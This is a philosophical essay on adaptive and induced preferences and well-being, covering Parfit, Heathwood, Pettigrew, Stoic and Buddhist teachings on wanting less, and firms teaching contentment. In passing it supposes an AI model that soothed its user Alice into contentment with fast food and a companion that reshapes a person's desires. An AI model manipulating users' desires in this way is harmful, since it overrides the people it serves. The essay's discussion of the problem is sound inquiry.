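In many of the standard examples, it isn't clear that anyone's preferences have changed. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good for her daughter to marry so young, but she can't feed her, and the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. Many writers, following Khader's classification, treat such forced trade-offs as a type of adaptive preference. The paper argues that they aren't, and that the term should apply only to psychological traits that lead people to make irrational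 or uninformed decisions that perpetuate their own oppression.

The label affects what outsiders do. The mother needs food or money, and a programme to change her attitude to child marriage would waste her time and wrong her by treating her account of her own situation as a symptom. The case for excluding forced trade-offs is strong, since better options would change what she does without changing what she wants. Ordinary people also seem to recognise that someone in such a situation can be reasonable. In *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, respondents often thought her attitudes had adapted but tended to see them as rational and free.

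Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, extends this reasoning to Nussbaum's own examples. She thinks Nussbaum confuses preferring something with yearning for it. A preference, for Baber, is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. People may have such a disposition without feeling any craving, and even without having heard of the thing they would choose. Someone who has never heard of Sanskrit might still prefer studying it to studying Spanish. Baber sets out the rankings like this:

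| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Grapes, no frustration | No grapes, no frustration | No grapes, frustration |
| Jayamma | Better job, no frustration | Current job, no frustration | Current job, frustration |
| Vasanti | Home, no beatings | Home, occasional beatings | No home, no beatings |

All three settle for their second choice because they believe they can't have their first. The fox and Jayamma avoid pointless frustration by not dwelling on their first choice. Vasanti was mistaken about her options, since her family, contrary to custom, took her back when she finally left. She went at once, which suggests she had never preferred being beaten.

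If Baber is right, a utilitarian doesn't need a list of goods to explain why these women were badly off. They preferred better lives and didn't get them. The utilitarian can also explain why getting what one wants is better than learning not to want it. As a dieter, Baber no longer craves cheese, but she would still eat it if it weren't fattening, so a convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off.

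Baber applies the same analysis to surveys in which women said that husbands may be justified in beating their wives. The proportion who said this fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39% to 10% over a similar period in Benin. She suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local code of conduct, and began to distinguish it from their own opinion once they learned how people live elsewhere. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, which fits her explanation but would also fit a real change in values.

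The difficulty is how much Baber includes in "all the relevant information". If it covers other people's moral codes, almost any change of mind could count as discovering what the person had preferred all along. The music service could then claim that its month of advertising helped the user discover that they had always preferred playlists to a quiet evening with a book.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes really change. Her example is the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, in which hostages became attached to their captors. One begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said years later that her values had changed. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages didn't take the chance to escape. Baber thinks such cases are rare among poor women, and she may be right. But she holds that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself, so her explanation of what was wrong with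 Jayamma's life doesn't apply to someone who has truly come to prefer captivity. For these cases, Nussbaum and Khader want a standard outside the person's preferences. Whether satisfying the new preference makes the person better off is a separate question.

### Whether adaptation matters

Adaptation plays little part in these explanations. Nussbaum objects to Vasanti's situation because nobody should have to put up with beatings, and Baber objects to it because Vasanti wanted something else. Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that philosophers should stop treating adaptation as an explanation. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

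A woman in a village without a school doesn't want to learn to read. One might object that illiteracy will limit her life, but it would limit her just as much if she lived next to a school and had got her preference from a pamphlet. One might also object that her elders hid from her what reading is for, but that would be just as wrong if there were plenty of schools and they had wanted to keep her away. Neither objection depends on her preference fitting what is available.

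Seena Eftekhari wrote *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* partly in reply to Dorsey. Eftekhari agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that these involve a mistake in reasoning, like that of the commuter who decides that fuel efficiency matters less because she can't get the efficient car. Eftekhari borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between judging an option by a single criterion and judging what to do all things considered. Whether an option is available bears only on the second judgement.

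On Eftekhari's account, people in the central cases change what their own reasons mean. Someone who wanted a job for its independence but couldn't get it might keep citing independence as a reason while using the word to mean being allowed to choose when to take lunch. Someone who simply took the next best job wouldn't be making this mistake. Eftekhari doesn't offer a rule for how much weight people should give to the fact that something is out of reach. Some may reasonably keep pursuing it because giving up would betray their most cherished values.

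This does give adaptation a role, because the lack of an option has caused a change that it can't justify. Dorsey could answer that the mistake is more general. A driver who decides that fuel efficiency doesn't matter because a salesman flattered her has reasoned just as badly, though the efficient car was on sale all along. That answer seems right, so the fault Eftekhari has found can be produced by adaptation but also by other influences. It is also a fault of reasoning, and a person can reason badly without being harmed.

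We can still judge particular changes in a preference by what the preference is for, including changes that a company causes. The music service's user once preferred a quiet evening with a book to a playlist, and now prefers the playlist. If they liked the book because it helped them sleep, and they still sleep badly, a month of advertising has given them no reason to think that sleep matters less.

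## Whether satisfying an induced desire benefits the person

After a month of persuasion, the music service's user rates playlists 9 and gets one every evening. Whether the service has benefited the user depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts the answers into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A company that maximises ratings would probably defend itself with a desire theory, since it can say it gives people what they want.

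### Adding up satisfied desires

On the simplest desire theory, a person's life goes better whenever the world is as they want it to be, and the benefit grows with how strongly they want it. Parfit thinks this counts too many things as benefits. If he meets a sick stranger, hopes for a cure and never learns that the stranger recovered, the recovery hasn't improved Parfit's own life. So he considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life. Another common refinement is that people benefit only from getting what they want while they still want it.

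Neither restriction concerns how a desire comes to match the world. Heathwood argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence* (2024) that, as far as self-interest goes, changing one's desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to fit one's desires. Suppose the user's ratings measure how strongly they want each kind of music. A user whom the service persuaded out of ten concerts then lost 10, rather than the 60 they lost by their original ratings, and only because the new desire is slightly weaker than the old one. If the service had pushed the rating for playlists up to 11, the user would have benefited.

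Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines an extreme case, a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. They are never frustrated, and they sink into lethargy because they have no reason to change anything. Forrester models the case on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a simulation of any experience they like. A desire theorist can reject Nozick's machine because people want real friends and real achievements, which it doesn't supply. That reply doesn't work against the desire machine, because it satisfies every desire its customers have.

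A desire theorist might count only some desires. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, notes that he would rather not have a headache, but feels no enthusiasm for not having one. If satisfying such a preference were enough, we could improve people's lives by making them want to avoid headaches they were never going to get. Bykvist therefore counts only what a person favours, which means roughly that they feel drawn to it, are glad of it or see it in a good light. This excludes some desires that are very easy to satisfy, but not the ones the desire machine produces, because the people who use it are delighted with everything.

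### The addictive drug

Parfit imagines telling a desire theorist that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if they don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will supply all the drug they need. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of their life carries on as before.

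Theories that add up satisfied desires, which Parfit calls summative, imply that causing the addiction benefits the addict. Suppose the frustrated wishes not to be an addict and, later, to be cured together count for minus 2,000 over a lifetime, and each morning's injection counts for plus 10. The addict breaks even after 200 mornings and is more than 100,000 ahead after thirty years. Parfit finds this implausible, and he seems right.

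Parfit shows that we can't ignore every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony strongly wants it to end, and would prefer not to have that desire, since without it they wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored the desire, agony couldn't be bad for them.

Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. The addict would rather not have become an addict, and already took the morning cravings into account in forming that preference, so they don't need to be counted again. Parfit uses the same idea to reject a very long life of barely worthwhile days, whose small pleasures add up to more than those of fifty splendid years.

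The difference between summative and global theories matters a great deal when one company can reach many people. Imagine that a phone manufacturer, at almost no cost, gives a hundred million customers a craving each morning for a particular chime, and then plays the chime. On a summative theory, the satisfied cravings add up to a very large benefit. On a global theory, we ask whether customers would prefer a life with these cravings or without them. Most would presumably prefer a life without them, so the manufacturer has done each of those customers a small harm.

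The global theory gives that answer only while customers still mind. Parfit's addict always regrets the addiction, but Alice, whose assistant soothed her into contentment with fast food, regrets nothing. Parfit discusses a similar difficulty in choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He might be glad of whichever he chose, and if that gladness settled the matter, each evening would be better than the other. He avoids the contradiction by comparing how strong his preferences would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read and only mildly glad to have gone out, he should read. But a persuader can then succeed by making people very glad of the lives it has led them into. This is harder than making them crave a chime, but a companion that someone talks to every day might manage it.

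### Faith's choice

Dale Dorsey objects to reshaping desires even when it leaves the person well off. In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), he describes Faith, an admired Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and is good enough to become one. She can take the final tests or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer her present job. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks that taking the pill would be imprudent and that people who fit their desires to the world sell themselves short.

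He argues that a fact can't count in favour of an action if it becomes a reason only because someone performs that action. Staying a pilot would satisfy Faith only if she took the pill, so that satisfaction is no reason to take it. This principle would rule out the music service's defence, because the enjoyment the service cites exists only because of the persuasion.

Heathwood replies with a version of the example in which there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer staying a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. She already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both careers. The job would simply begin to appeal to her. This case has the same structure as the original, so Dorsey seems committed to saying that thinking longer would be a mistake, which sounds wrong.

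Heathwood suspects that three features of the original story bias us. People dislike mind-altering pills, Faith's ambition is long-standing, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. He gives another example without these features, in which Riesen is choosing between white and gray paint for his house. Riesen prefers white now but would prefer gray if he kept thinking, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. Heathwood thinks Riesen will be equally well off whatever he does.

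In a further case, Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather or whether he will later like the climate he lives in. He should obviously take the drug that makes him like the cold, yet the only reason to choose it over the other is a desire that the drug itself would create.

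Steven's case is a good reason to reject the principle that created desires never count. But he has no existing preference about the weather, so the case doesn't show that satisfying a created desire can make up for frustrating one that a person already had. Riesen does have a faint existing preference, but he changes it himself. If a company with too much gray paint had arranged for him to keep thinking, he would be no worse off on Heathwood's view. Any complaint against the company would have to be about something other than his well-being.

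Heathwood also points out that someone who agrees with Dorsey about Faith needn't separate prudence from well-being. Henry Sidgwick considered and eventually rejected the idea that a person's future good is whatever they would want now if they could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on this view she would be better off as one.

Forrester explains the drawbacks of that solution. People generally pursue what they want, so if they lose a desire they become less likely to get its object. Nearly every change therefore looks bad when judged by the desires people have beforehand, which implies that adults should never have given up their childhood ambitions. Judging by the desires people have afterwards has the opposite problem, because it favors desires that are easy to satisfy. A wish to take up woodworking seems better to acquire than a wish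 to go to Mars, and the best desires to acquire would be ones that the world already satisfies, which are the ones the desire machine provides.

### Replacing someone's attachments

Faith would give up one ambition, but the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would take away nearly everything he cared about. He is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking, and the pill would leave him wanting none of these. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts the case so that Arneson would afterwards want only to read about science, and would happily spend his days doing so. He would have had a happy and fulfilling life without the pill, but it would raise his lifetime satisfaction on every general measure. No one is deceiving him, and because those measures include satisfaction with his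 life as a whole, Parfit's appeal to global preferences no longer gives a reason to reject the pill.

If well-being is just satisfaction of this kind, Arneson should take the pill. John Rawls complained that such theories turn people into "bare persons", who will drop any loyalty for a life that promises more satisfaction. St. Jules does not object to someone who really is like that. But if Arneson would rather keep Sam and the mountain bike, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however content it made him.

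One could object that people are often wrong about their own good. A young man who refuses to save for old age neglects desires he will have later, and Arneson may be neglecting the desires of the man who would spend his days reading. St. Jules answers that the young man will grow old whether or not he saves, but the man who spends his days reading will exist only if Arneson takes the pill, so Arneson neglects no one's desires by refusing it.

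Perhaps the pill would be good for Arneson but wrong to force on him. St. Jules doubts that a rule against forcing him would have any point if he stood to benefit. That doubt seems too quick, because we let patients refuse operations that would help them and don't usually think the right to refuse is pointless. St. Jules accepts the practical argument that ignoring consent tends to make people worse off and destroy trust, but thinks the pill would be bad for Arneson even without those effects.

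Arneson suggested that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The two sets of desires might be too different to compare. St. Jules notes that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident, or to stop someone from doing it on purpose. He answers the complaint that the example is fantastic by saying he thinks it reasonably likely that people will one day be able to reprogram artificial minds in this way.

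St. Jules's own solution is a "preference-affecting" view, which holds that it is good to satisfy preferences but not to create new satisfied ones. It is modelled on a position in population ethics that favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On this view, if Arneson takes the pill, his wish to stay with Sam is frustrated, and his new love of reading can't make up for that. When a reader asked why people may then change their own preferences by practice, St. Jules replied that they usually already want to.

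If created desires count for nothing, Steven has no reason to choose the drug that will make him like the cold over the one that will make him like warm weather. But a preference-affecting view can treat satisfying a created desire as neutral and frustrating one as bad. The drug for warm weather would then be worse, because it would give Steven a desire that Fargo will frustrate every winter. On this version of the view, a music service does not benefit listeners by satisfying the taste for playlists it created in them, but it would harm them if it created the taste and then withdrew the playlists.

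Forrester thinks someone with hardly any desires would benefit from acquiring some. The view can't easily explain why, because a person who cares about nothing has no desires that could be frustrated. St. Jules also expects people who hold this kind of view to give relatively less priority to preventing human extinction, because they don't count the happy lives that would follow as a reason to prevent it. He considers a compromise in which satisfying a created desire counts once the gain passes some threshold, but thinks it still imposes too much on people.

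### Which self should judge

Bykvist tries to do without a single judge. Suppose someone can lead life A or life B, and these numbers show how much she would like or dislike each of them:

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads B | 8 | 6 |

She will prefer A whichever life she leads, which suggests that A is better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while living it and would like B while living it, which suggests that B is better. Bykvist gives up the idea that her preference between the lives determines which is better for her. On his view, B is better because her attitude to B if she leads B is 6, while her attitude to A if she leads A is 0. Her attitude to a life she doesn't lead is irrelevant.

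By this rule, Alice is better off with her soothing assistant if she likes her present life more than she would have liked the healthier one. Her earlier horror at the prospect doesn't count. But Bykvist assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and he says he hasn't dealt with conflicts between desires at different times, or with creating new desires and satisfying them. He also observes that our ideals aren't conditional on our continuing to hold them. He wants to be honest and healthy in future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. Alice's request to her assistant was of that kind, which is some reason to give weight to what she wanted then.

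Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, evaluates a choice by taking a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves assign to it. His example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job as a conservation officer. Her past and present selves each value police work at 2, but police training would lead her to value it at 18. She would value conservation work at 6 throughout. If her past, present and future selves count equally, police work averages about 7.3, compared with 6 for conservation work, so she should join the police.

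Pettigrew is uneasy that the same sums could imply that someone living under oppression should learn to value it instead of working for reform, a result he calls monstrous. He thinks it is often reasonable for people to give less weight to selves whose values are further from their present ones. On this view, Aneri should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

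The music service's user values playlists at 4 before persuasion and 9 afterwards, and values concerts at 10 throughout, so concerts score higher however the two selves are weighted. If persuasion raised the value of playlists to 20, playlists would score higher once the persuaded self had more than three-eighths of the weight. A persuader might get around the discount for distant values by changing the person's desires slowly, since each new self's values would then be close to those of the one before.

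Pettigrew also discusses Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who arranges to give his estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise to refuse if he later asks her to cancel the gift. Years later, he asks. Parfit thinks she should refuse, and Pettigrew explains this by how far the husband's values have changed. Alice's instruction to refuse later requests for junk food is very similar, except that the wife did not cause her husband's change of heart.

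In a later paper, *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the averages to people whom a government nudges into a choice that changes their values. Someone who now values parenthood at 8 and a childless life at 12 might value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 against 12, and Pettigrew would allow the nudge if the person's later weighting also favoured it. The person's approval before and after the choice isn't enough if it ignores how much they value each life. Someone might prefer parenthood by 128 to 120 now and by 12 to 8 after becoming a parent, but still do better to stay childless and keep valuing that life at 120, because parenthood scores only 99 with the same weights.

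On Pettigrew's account, a desire that someone else produced can justify itself if it is strong enough. He does object to governments, and perhaps other very powerful actors, shaping the aims of people who haven't yet decided how much weight to give their future selves. But he objects because this is an abuse of power, and his objection would apply even if those people were better off.

We may not have to judge an induced desire from a single point in time. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for them from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person values. Forming the preference may be bad for someone when judged from before they had it, even though satisfying it is good for them once they do. This fits Amy, who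 now loves the tennis that her parents were wrong to force on her. If Terlazzo is right, the music service can't excuse its persuasion by pointing to the user's enjoyment, and a regulator wouldn't benefit the user by taking the playlists away.

### Pleasure and objective goods

Hedonism correctly implies that the addictive drug doesn't benefit the person, since the injections produce no pleasure. The other cases are harder for hedonism. Arneson would enjoy life more after taking the pill, and Forrester points out that the desire machine gives its customers pleasure as well as satisfied desires, so a hedonist should recommend both the pill and the machine.

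Parfit's examples of what an objective list might count as bad include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. On such a list, manipulation is bad for its victims even if they are content, though enough goods might outweigh it. Heathwood notes that many objective theories also list the satisfaction of desires as a good, so the dispute about Faith arises for those theories too.

Other theories combine desires with a standard for judging them. Parfit suggests that what is good for people may be having things such as knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and that neither the having nor the wanting is worth much alone. Forrester proposes that desires, like beliefs and fears, can be more or less fitting, and that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more worth wanting. What is worth wanting can differ between creatures, as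 dog food does for dogs and people. The desire machine would make its customers want every injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying such desires does them little good. Forrester prefers this standard to requiring that new desires grow coherently out of old ones, because his present desires are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five.

Suppose that nobody wants the drug or the pill beforehand. The theories then compare as follows:

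| What counts | Addictive drug | Replacement pill | Cost of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | No benefit | Benefit | No objection to reshaping that people enjoy |
| Sum of satisfied desires | Benefit | Benefit | Manufactured cravings count as gifts |
| Preferences about whole lives | Harm | Benefit | No objection once people strongly approve of their new lives |
| Desires held beforehand | Harm | Harm | Growing up looks like a mistake |
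| Preferences, with no credit for creating them | Harm | Harm | Acquiring and satisfying new desires never improves a life in itself |
| Fitting desires | Little or no benefit | Depends on what the new desires are for | Someone has to decide what is worth wanting |
| Objective goods | No benefit | Depends on the list | People can be wrong about their own good even when fully informed |

An objective list theorist can object more easily to the pill that would end Arneson's marriage than to the music service. Love plausibly belongs on a list of goods, while concerts are no more likely to be on the theorist's list than on Nussbaum's. The theorist could still object that the service manipulated the user. That objection would not apply if the service had openly offered a good introduction to recorded music. Then only someone who gave weight to what the user had wanted beforehand could count the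 missed concerts as a loss. That person would also have to count missed football as a loss for a music teacher's pupil who used to love it, unless the pupil had asked for the lessons.

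## Learning to want less

Music students expect their lessons to give them new desires, while some other teachers offer to help people want less. Stoic philosophers and Buddhist monks taught this to students who sought it out, and many people still consider it wise. But an employer who doesn't want to raise wages also has an obvious reason to teach staff to want less.

### Epictetus and the ball game

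Epictetus argues in *The Handbook* that our opinions, aims and desires are in our power, but our bodies, property and reputations aren't, since illness or other people can take them from us. Someone who wants public office will be miserable if they don't get it, and meanwhile they have to please whoever grants it. Epictetus, who had once been a slave, calls the person who grants it their master. He advises wanting only what nobody else can withhold, and otherwise wishing for events "to happen as they do happen".

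Epictetus still expects people to go out and do things. A man going to the public baths should expect other bathers to push, scold and steal, and he should go there wanting both a bath and a will in harmony with nature. If a thief spoils the bath, the man can still keep his temper. *How magnanimity is consistent with care* compares life to a ball game, in which good players care about throwing and catching well but nobody thinks the ball itself is good or bad. A traveller likewise chooses the captain, the crew and the day of sailing with care, and he has done his part even if a storm comes.

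In *Of indifference*, Epictetus quotes the earlier Stoic Chrysippus, who said he would keep choosing what accords with nature as long as the future was uncertain. He would seek illness only if he knew he was fated to be ill. A Stoic with a fever should therefore call a doctor, and an employee has no reason to stop asking for a raise while the answer might still be yes.

Accepting what we can't change is easier to defend than wishing for it. Epictetus recommends both because he believes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* explains, that a divine intelligence makes the world the best it can be. Someone without that belief may still spare themselves frustration by accepting a low wage, but has no reason to think the wage is for the best. Epictetus would also give up more for calm than most people would. He writes that it is better to die of hunger without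 grief or fear than to live in luxury and be troubled.

### Craving and effort

In his first sermon, translated on Access to Insight as the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, the Buddha lists not getting what one desires as a form of suffering, along with sickness, ageing and death. He traces suffering to craving, whether for pleasure, for existence or for annihilation, and teaches that suffering ends when craving does. The way to end craving is an eightfold path that includes right speech, right livelihood and right concentration. He rejects self-mortification, such as starving oneself, because he considers it as useless as indulgence.

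Epictetus moves desire to safer objects, whereas the Buddha wants craving to stop completely. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the monk Ānanda tells a visitor named Uṇṇābha that monks abandon desire partly by developing a concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path could never end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery, and whether that desire subsided when he got there. Uṇṇābha says yes, and Ānanda explains that a monk's desire for liberation subsides in the same way once he attains it.

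Until a monk reaches awakening, he is supposed to want it badly. In *Relentlessly*, the Buddha credits his own awakening to unrelenting exertion and to discontent with the good qualities he had already developed. He tells monks to resolve to let their flesh and blood dry up rather than relax their efforts. The translator explains that contentment is a virtue for material needs, but that monks shouldn't apply it to the state of their minds. A conscientious monk might therefore report low satisfaction for years while costing his monastery very little.

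### Sparing people frustration

Giving up a hopeless want can make sense even without a belief in providence or liberation. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the period in which the Stoics and Epicureans founded their schools, and defends it mainly on the grounds that it makes people happier. A hopeless want brings anxiety beforehand and disappointment afterwards. It can be unpleasant in itself, like an itch, and pursuing it uses up time and money that the person could spend on other wants. Someone who burns the photographs of a lover who won't come back is being sensible, and Breakey sees no reason to deny that they are acting autonomously. They are also taking back some control from the lover, much as Epictetus recommended.

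Breakey distinguishes learning to want less from resignation. Resigned people aren't happy. They still want something, but repeated failure or contempt has taught them that their wants don't count. An employer or a government could easily mistake them for people who have adapted, since neither group complains much.

A woman who can't get a job may be wise to stop wanting one, but it doesn't follow that jobs aren't worth having or that her daughters should do without them. Breakey thinks adapted preferences can give a person good reasons to consent to something, but not give a society good reasons to distribute opportunities in a particular way. Anyone who teaches contentment therefore has to be more careful than someone who only practises it, because pupils may be able to get things their teacher couldn't.

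### Freedom without wishes

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin describes giving up unattainable desires as a retreat to an "inner citadel". A tyrant has no hold over someone who no longer cares about property, prison or family. Berlin compares this to cutting off a wounded leg and then training oneself to want nothing that requires a leg. He grants that self-denial may bring serenity and spiritual strength, and that a man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy may be freer than if the enemy had captured him. But Berlin thinks the man would have been freer if he had defeated the enemy.

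Berlin rejects the idea that being free means being able to do what one wishes. Suppose a man wishes to do ten things and the law forbids eight of them. A ruler could make him able to do everything he wishes either by repealing the eight bans or by getting rid of the eight wishes. By that definition, Berlin says, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who managed the second would have liberated his subjects or customers, even though he had created the opposite of political freedom. Berlin would rather count how many doors are open, including those that nobody wants to go through. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The instability of freedom as noninterference* that open doors aren't enough, because people also need to be safe from anyone with the power to shut them.

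These arguments are only about freedom, so the tyrant's subjects may still be worse off in other ways. The arguments also don't show that Stoics are easy to rule. The tyrant's subjects no longer want to disobey, but a Stoic who has lost the fear of prison may want to and can. Taking away people's desire for comfort and safety could make them much harder to govern, so a ruler has to be selective about which desires to remove.

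In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagines a state that grows people in bottles and trains each caste to like the life it has assigned them. Nurses give infants electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers, and recordings tell sleeping children of the Beta caste that they are glad not to work as hard as Alphas. The director of the hatchery thinks the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". Mustapha Mond, one of the world's rulers, says that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

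The state teaches workers to hate flowers for economic reasons. It used to encourage them to love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there, but a love of nature didn't keep the factories busy. It now teaches them to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require elaborate equipment as well as transport. The state is therefore replacing wants that are awkward to satisfy with ones that keep the economy running, rather than simply making people want less.

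Mond has a serious defence. His people are healthy and cheerful, and when the government once populated Cyprus entirely with Alphas, civil war broke out because nobody was willing to keep doing the menial jobs. It is hard to explain what is wrong with his world by only adding up satisfied desires. Berlin can explain it, because people there have almost no options and had no say, as infants, in which options they would grow up to want.

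### Five teachers

Most teaching of contentment is less voluntary than a monk's self-training and less brutal than the hatchery's. A therapist may help a client accept his wife's death at his request, and a school may teach children moderation. A firm may answer a request for better pay with a course in acceptance, and a state may teach the poor to be content when it could relieve their poverty.

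| | Who chooses? | Is the method open? | Can the learner leave? | Could the learner get what they wanted? | Does the teacher save money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | The monk | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Therapist | The client | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| School | Adults | Mostly | Not for years | Sometimes | Very little |
| Firm | The firm | Yes, though its motive may not be | By giving up the job | Yes, if the firm can afford it | Yes |
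| State | The state | It varies | Hardly | Yes, at least in part | Yes |

Suppose the monk's parents had sent him to the monastery at six, and he had learned the same discipline. He may be living well, but no one could defend his training by saying that he chose it. In the preface to Elster, Holton treats Stoic and Buddhist practice as rational character planning because its practitioners want desires that fit the world, a wish that a six-year-old doesn't have. But schoolchildren don't choose their lessons in moderation either, and few people think those lessons manipulative, so choice seems to matter most when the learner is capable of choosing.

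Now suppose the therapist spikes the client's tea with a drug that dulls his attachment to his wife. This is plainly manipulation, even though she can't come back and the therapist gains nothing. Colburn's objection to covert influence applies here. But openness doesn't remove every objection. If the firm announced that the course costs £200 per employee and that the raise would have cost £2,000 a year, the staff would know exactly what the firm was doing and could still object to their pay.

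If the monastery locks its gates, we can infer less from the monk's contentment, because he may be making the best of captivity. Employees in a town with only one employer are in a similar position. But even the freedom to leave is a weak safeguard here, because people leave a job when they want something it doesn't give them, and the firm's course is meant to reduce such wants. Huxley's state exiles its misfits to remote islands, where Mond says they will meet the most interesting people in the world, but hardly anyone else would want to go.

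The client's case also changes if his wife is missing and may be alive, because a therapist who taught him to stop hoping might end a search that would have found her. The firm is easier to defend if higher wages would bankrupt it, since helping the staff to live with their pay may then be a kindness. But whether a higher wage is attainable depends on how many people are trying to get it. Epictetus puts other people's decisions outside our power, and a worker acting alone can't control what the firm decides to pay. Three hundred workers who are prepared to strike may be able to change that decision. If the firm persuades each of them separately that the wage is beyond their control, nobody strikes, and the wage really is beyond their control.

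A state has still more influence over what its pupils can get. *The Dīgha Nikāya* (Bretfeld, 2025) introduces a Buddhist discourse about a king who failed to give property to the needy. Poverty spread, and people began to steal. The king gave property to the first thieves, which encouraged others to steal. He then started beheading thieves instead, and people armed themselves with swords. Over many generations, the human lifespan fell from eighty thousand years to ten. Bretfeld thinks the main point is that political failure caused the moral decline. The decline starts with the king's failure to give, not with the poor wanting too much, so the discourse gives little support to a ruler who preaches contentment to avoid paying for relief.

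Finally, suppose a charity with no connection to the firm taught the same course to the same workers. Most people would object less, though the workers would end up with the same pay and the same wants. The firm might reply that this is unfair, since a course that benefits the workers does so whoever pays for it.

### The effects of acceptance and gratitude training

Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to stop struggling against painful thoughts and feelings and to act on their values. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Clinically Relevant Mental and Physical Health Problems* (A-Tjak et al., 2015) combined 39 randomised trials. Patients who received the therapy did better than those on waiting lists or in usual care, and about as well as those who received established treatments. These results suggest that the therapy could help the therapist's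 client, but they are weaker evidence about the firm's staff, who aren't patients and for whom accepting a feeling of resentment is different from accepting the wage that caused it.

Gratitude exercises, such as listing things to be thankful for, have smaller effects. *Gratitude Interventions* (Cregg and Cheavens, 2021) combined 27 studies and found that the exercises reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the comparison group was on a waiting list than when it did another activity, so part of the benefit may come from having something to do. The paper advises people who want to reduce these symptoms to choose treatments with stronger evidence.

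Results from workplaces are discouraging. *Employee Well-being Outcomes from Individual-level Mental Health Interventions* (Fleming, 2024) analysed survey data from 46,336 British workers. Those who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training and mindfulness seemed no better off than those who hadn't. The data come from a single point in time, so it is possible that unhappier workers signed up more often and the programmes helped them catch up.

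Some evidence suggests that gratitude and calm make people less inclined to protest. Ksenofontov and Becker (2020), in *The Harmful Side of Thanks*, ran five studies of situations in which a member of a powerful group wronged people in a weaker group and then helped them. Those who thanked the helper became less willing to protest, apparently because they forgave the helper and came to see the system as more legitimate. Ford and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Is Personal*, asked Americans to keep daily diaries about politics. People who managed to calm themselves by rethinking an upsetting event or seeking distraction felt better but were less motivated to volunteer or protest. Neither paper tested a course like the firm's, and thanking someone who has wronged you is a special case. Still, the findings make it plausible that such a course could save the firm money while doing little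 for the staff.

### When the teacher gains

A critic could argue that the saving is enough to make the firm's course manipulative, however open and voluntary it is:

1. If a teacher saves money when pupils stop wanting something, the saving explains why the teacher is teaching them to stop.
2. A teacher whose reason is the saving is shaping the pupils for the teacher's purposes, not their own.
3. Shaping people's wants for one's own purposes is manipulation.

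The claim about explanation is false for some teachers. A hospital saves money when a dying patient accepts that more chemotherapy won't help, but a good doctor would give the same advice even if the drugs were free. We can test a teacher's motive by asking what they would do if there were nothing to save. For the firm's 300 employees, the raise would cost £600,000 a year and the course £60,000. If the firm had already granted the raise and would still pay for the course, it presumably thinks the course is good for the staff, but if it would lose interest, it was offering the course to save money.

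Even if the trainer is sincere and nobody means to make them docile, the staff may be taking a course because it saves the firm money. The firm might have tried a dozen courses, each run by someone who believed in it, and renewed whichever led to the fewest pay claims.

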